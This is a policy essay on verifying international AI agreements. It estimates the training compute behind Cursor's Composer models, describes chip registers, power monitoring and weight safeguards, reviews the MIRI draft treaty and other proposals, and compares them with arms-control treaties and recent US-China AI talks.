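The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trained the downloaded model further, mainly on computer code, then used large-scale reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Lee Robinson of Cursor said only about a quarter of the computation behind the finished model came from the base. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's own share of the computation at 85 percent. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* divides the rest equally between Kimi K2 and K2.5.

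These percentages allow a rough estimate of the size of Cursor's training. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and then used about 15 trillion more for K2.5. At six FLOP per active weight for each token, the total is:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (3.05 × 10^13) ≈ 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP

If the original training was 15 percent of the computation, Cursor's 85 percent was about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, between five and six times as much. Finishing it in four and a half months would take about 7,000 H100s and 11 MW, just enough for satellites to detect the site reliably. The estimate could be well off, because Cursor may count computation differently and reinforcement learning often uses chips less efficiently. But the project clearly needed far more than 16 chips in an office.

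The same has happened at the frontier, where xAI's own chart for the 2025 launch of Grok 4 showed about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Research into these methods also takes a lot of computation. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports more than 400,000 chip-hours of experiments, including one run of 100,000. It also finds that researchers can predict a model's eventual performance from the early part of a run, but that the methods that look best in small runs can be worse in large ones. A hidden developer with few chips could therefore choose the wrong method.

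Developers can therefore use post-training to add a narrow skill cheaply, but pushing a model's general ability to the frontier again takes industrial-scale resources. Cursor seems to have reached the limits of building on somebody else's model. It says it is training its next one from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computation and the Colossus 2 data center. On the estimate above, that would be about 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

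An agreement could cover the industrial part by counting all the training that went into a model, including that of any model it was built on. If it counted only the newest stage, a developer could split a large run into smaller ones, each under the limit. Some draft agreements have a separate threshold for post-training.

Large-scale reinforcement learning may be harder to recognize than pretraining. In Cursor's system, some chips generate attempts at programming tasks while others update the weights, and the two groups work independently. The first group does much the same work as chips that serve customers, so it might not produce the steady power rhythm that inspectors would look for. The two groups may also be easier to place in separate buildings than pretraining chips, because they mainly exchange text and occasional copies of the weights. Inspectors could probably find a single large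 site, but they might mistake the training there for serving customers.

### Guarding and monitoring a trained model

Before a developer publishes a model, inspectors can check that its weights stay where they should. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests encrypting every copy so that only chips with a built-in control can read it. A thief could not run a stolen copy on other hardware, and inspectors could confirm where the model was in use. Today's chip security features would need a lot of work before rival governments could depend on them.

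Another option is to let chips run models while making it hard for them to train large ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry users' questions and the model's answers, but not the adjustments that chips must exchange during a large training run. This would hinder training a frontier model much more than making small modifications to an existing one. For example, one group of 128 H200s could do all the recorded training for the Indian-language model in about 17 days.

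Inspectors could also monitor large-scale use of finished models by states. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that occupy thousands of advanced chips for months, partly because checking anything smaller would mean intruding on consumer hardware and measuring much more precisely. Their proposals would cover a company that serves millions of users, or a government that runs large numbers of AI hackers day and night. They admit that a frontier model might be dangerous even in small-scale use, and the Firefox attacks are an example. Interviews and whistleblowers would help less with small projects than with large ones, because very few people need to know about a small project.

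Rules on release are simpler to check because publishing a model is a public act, but nobody can recall the copies once people have downloaded them. Daley similarly argues that detecting a secret, prohibited training run only after somebody has copied the model provides information but no warning. Inspectors would therefore have to test a model before its developer released it, then confirm that the published weights were the ones they had tested. A cryptographic fingerprint would make it easy to confirm the weights, but the tests may miss abilities that somebody could later bring out by modifying the model.

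Governments have been reluctant to restrict releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open software, points to benefits such as a national model trained on public computers in Switzerland and offline crop diagnosis for East African farmers. Supporters of restrictions can cite GLM-5.2, which refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An agreement could allow most releases and cover only models above a certain level of ability, but the parties would have to agree on how to measure ability.

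Developers may also be able to build in safeguards that survive modification. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data for models with about 7 billion weights. This did not hurt the models' performance on unrelated tasks, and the safeguard withstood further training on as many as 300 million tokens. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a question. They were also much smaller than frontier models, and a government could do far more training than the researchers tried. The developer has to choose the data before pretraining begins, so inspectors would need to check this safeguard while the model was still in a large data center.

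## What inspection systems have been proposed for AI, and what do they borrow?

Negotiators would have to combine chip counts, power meters, site visits and rules on finished models into one system. The most detailed attempt is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, the source of the 16-chip limit that Parshall tested. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to halt, possibly for decades, progress towards AI far more capable than people at every mental task, but they acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to sign.

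### A limit far below today's models

The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, about a thousandth of the largest run known today. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed that limit. Developers could keep running those models but not train new ones of that size. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval in advance, and smaller runs would have no oversight.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they propose limiting computation instead. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much computation it takes to make a dangerous model, and because better methods will let developers build more capable models with the same amount.

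Scher and colleagues cite precedents for the main rules they propose. The FLOP limit resembles a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The promise not to hide sites from satellites comes from American and Soviet missile treaties, the permanent cameras from nuclear inspections, and the challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention. They note that a precedent shows a rule is feasible but doesn't show that it will work.

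The proposed treaty would require each country to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days, listing its location, the type and number of chips, their connections and, where available, their serial numbers. The country would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centers could remain privately owned, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into monitored sites and use them remotely. This would concentrate the chips further, making AI easier to inspect.

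Under the draft treaty, a council of the United States and China would initially run the inspection system, supported by a technical body. Inspectors from both countries would have to be at the site and approve each run above 10^22 FLOP in writing, after examining its code and data. They could not take storage devices away, but the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both governments. Developers would therefore reveal their methods to a rival power, which is the kind of exposure that Coe and Vaynman expect will prevent agreements. The draft allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreigners at military and other sensitive sites, which makes the treaty easier to accept but also makes those sites the obvious place to cheat.

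A limit on FLOP spares inspectors from judging purposes, but the draft treaty's restrictions on research would require them to do so. It would ban or control work on more efficient training, training spread across many sites and better AI chips, while allowing work on uses such as drug discovery. Inspectors would interview researchers, monitor their workplaces and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, so governments could track many of them. But a small group with ordinary computers might find a better training method, and its work could look like permitted research. Inspections of biological laboratories face the same difficulty.

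### Clusters that nobody registered

The draft includes a schedule for finding clusters of different sizes. The times in the middle column assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half their peak speed.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time needed to reach 10^24 FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
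| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The authorities would register most clusters at about the time those clusters could first be used to break the ban. But the treaty's text gives countries only 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which looks unrealistic if its own schedule allows two years for the smallest.

Each country would search its own territory using sales records, inspections, offers to buy chips and police stings. Foreign governments would rely on satellites, spot checks of sales records, interviews and whistleblowers, who would be offered asylum.

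A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council ordering a challenge inspection. This is faster than under the CWC, but the council must first agree unanimously, so the rule as written would let the United States or China block an inspection on its own territory. That is closer to the BWC, where a Security Council veto can stop an investigation, than to the CWC, where stopping an inspection takes a three-quarters vote. This is a serious weakness in a treaty meant to reassure the United States and China about each other, although both would still have inspectors at declared sites and their own intelligence agencies.

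A country would also receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year, enough to follow up specific intelligence but far too few to search for hidden sites. On Parshall's assumptions, two hidden sites with 16 chips each could reach 10^24 FLOP in less than two years. Inspectors would have to randomly visit about 78 percent of the 235,000 American sites that could hide one to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the two.

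Missing such a small violation may not matter much, because the resulting model would be far behind the frontier. The low limit adds violations that are nearly impossible to find, but it does not make large ones harder to find.

### Modifying a model under the draft

The draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for training that starts from an existing model. Scher and colleagues concede that governments cannot stop people from using weights that developers have already published, but think governments can prevent large modifications. The table applies the draft's limits to four projects from 2025 and 2026, assuming 40 percent of peak speed for the first three.

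| Project | Estimated training after the original run | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| s1 (distillation) | 10^19 FLOP | No oversight |
| Indian-language model | 8 × 10^22 FLOP | Approval needed |
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero | 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Banned |

The limit would stop industrial-scale modification but not the cheapest methods. A developer could leave a cluster of up to 16 H100s unregistered, the same number used to train s1.

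A bigger gap in the draft is the use of finished models. The draft concentrates on training because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not seem capable enough to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that monitoring would become harder and more intrusive if governments waited until models were more capable. Much more capable models have since been released, including some that anyone can download.

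### Limits a thousand times higher

Three other proposals set specific limits, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. *Building the Pause Button*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, would ban training above 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, would both set the limit at 10^27 FLOP.

| | Scher and colleagues | *Building the Pause Button* | *A Narrow Path* | *Keep the Future Human* |
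|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training banned above | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Licence or monitoring from | 10^22 FLOP | No figure | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Register of chip locations | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Checks at declared sites | American and Chinese inspectors, cameras, meters | Inspectors, cameras | Inspectors | Cryptographic proof of training, no inspectors |
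| Search for hidden sites | Satellites, power data, interviews, whistleblowers | None listed | Satellites, aircraft, power data | None listed |
| Rule after training | Ban above 10^23 FLOP | None listed | Licence for changes that increase ability | None listed |
| H100s needed to break the ban in two years | 16 | 160 | 16,000 | 16,000 |

The last row uses the same assumptions as Scher and colleagues' schedule. If a violator instead used 16-bit numbers and ran its chips at 40 percent of peak speed, it would need two and a half times as many chips.

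With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, a two-year violation at one site would need at least 26 MW, which satellites could probably detect. Inspectors could then concentrate on a few hundred large data centers and treat them much like chemical plants. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, the violation would need only about 26 kW, and inspectors would face the problem they had with breweries in Iraq.

But a proposal with a high limit can still cover small sites. *A Narrow Path* would also regulate clusters faster than 10^17 FLOP per second, or about 100 H100s, which are too few to spot by satellite. It would set a hard cap on speed of 10^19 FLOP per second, about 10,000 H100s. At 40 percent of peak speed, a cluster of that size would take nearly eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

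A high limit also becomes less protective over time. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in a little over six years. Governments would then have to either lower the limit and accept the inspection problems found in biology, or slow the research that makes training more efficient.

### What the record of past treaties suggests

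In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Uppsala University, June 2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari looked for a model for AI inspection in 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms-control treaties. Treaties between two countries had the parties inspect each other 95 percent of the time. Treaties with more parties used an institution's inspectors 47 percent of the time, about ten times as often as two-party treaties did. Institutions also relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as much as states that inspected each other did.

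They recommend a new organization for AI modelled on the OPCW, especially in how it works with industry, because hundreds of states cannot easily inspect one another and governments would find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. This is a reasonable case for a worldwide treaty, but if an agreement began with only the United States and China, the same figures would favour mutual inspection, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The figures also show only which arrangements states agreed to, not which ones caught cheating.

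The new body would have three layers. A permanent monitoring network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, along with information that companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and others when the data looked unusual or a state asked. Finally, data that looked suspicious enough would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to make an accusation.

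The automatic trigger addresses the main reason that states have never used the CWC's challenge inspections, and it is the opposite of Scher and colleagues' unanimous vote. It would work best with a high compute threshold, because thousands of ordinary businesses could set off a low one. A government could still refuse to admit inspectors.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues see three places where the comparison with arms control fails:

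- **Dual use:** Sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.
- **Staff:** Inspectors at the OPCW and its nuclear counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses expertise because it limits staff to seven years.
- **Speed:** The CWC's procedures from 1997 still largely work, but AI changes so much every 6 to 24 months that inspectors would have to keep revising theirs.

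The argument about dual use is overstated, because chips are more like chemical reactors, which the OPCW already inspects, than like sarin. The argument about pay is more convincing, because inspectors would need to understand the methods of companies that could hire them away.

In a second Uppsala study, *Trust but Quantify* (September 2026), Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensively they provide for verification. The researchers gave the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, followed by whether inspections start automatically and how many stages of a weapon's life they cover. The BWC scored 18.8, compared with 58.7 for START I, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions, which the researchers attribute mainly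 to the politics of the negotiations.

This fits the history of the BWC protocol, but the scores are only a rough guide, since the BWC scored slightly higher than the Antarctic Treaty, which lets its main parties inspect one another's stations at any time. Wan and colleagues think states could accept reporting and inspections triggered by agreed events more easily than deep access to AI models and training data.

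### Pledges and voluntary reports

Vaynman and Volpe would avoid most of these inspections by regulating conduct that other states can observe. Scher and colleagues suggest a pledge of this kind in the first stage of a possible path to their own treaty. States would promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. A victim could invite investigators, as Ukraine did after a suspected chemical attack, without anyone having to enter the attacker's data centers. But the investigators might not be able to tell who was responsible or whether AI was involved.

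Voluntary reports are another modest option. The BWC's parties agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year and expanded the reports in 1991. The reports now cover high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks and vaccine plants. No inspectorate checks them, and the Soviet Union took part while hiding its weapons programme. For most of the scheme's history, fewer than half of the parties submitted a report in a given year, although participation has risen recently.

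Reports on AI could be more useful than reports on biology because outsiders can check some of what they contain. In the second stage of their proposal, Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China tell each other confidentially every year about their most consequential AI systems and the location and capacity of their data centers. The two countries would also announce large training runs in advance. If one country left a 100 MW data center off its list, the other could probably see it from space, whereas an unlisted biological laboratory would look like any other building.

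### First steps by the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue and China called it the AI dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the difference in names matters less than it sounds. The next exchange was due by November.

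On 19 November Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that they also agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions, but that neither side has explained how this would work. This rule governs conduct, and outsiders would find it very hard to check because a strike ordered by a person can look the same as one ordered by a machine.

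None of these announcements provides for inspections. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how to turn broad goals into claims that the other side can check. The researchers group the methods into oversight, technical proof and controls built into infrastructure, and say that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing.
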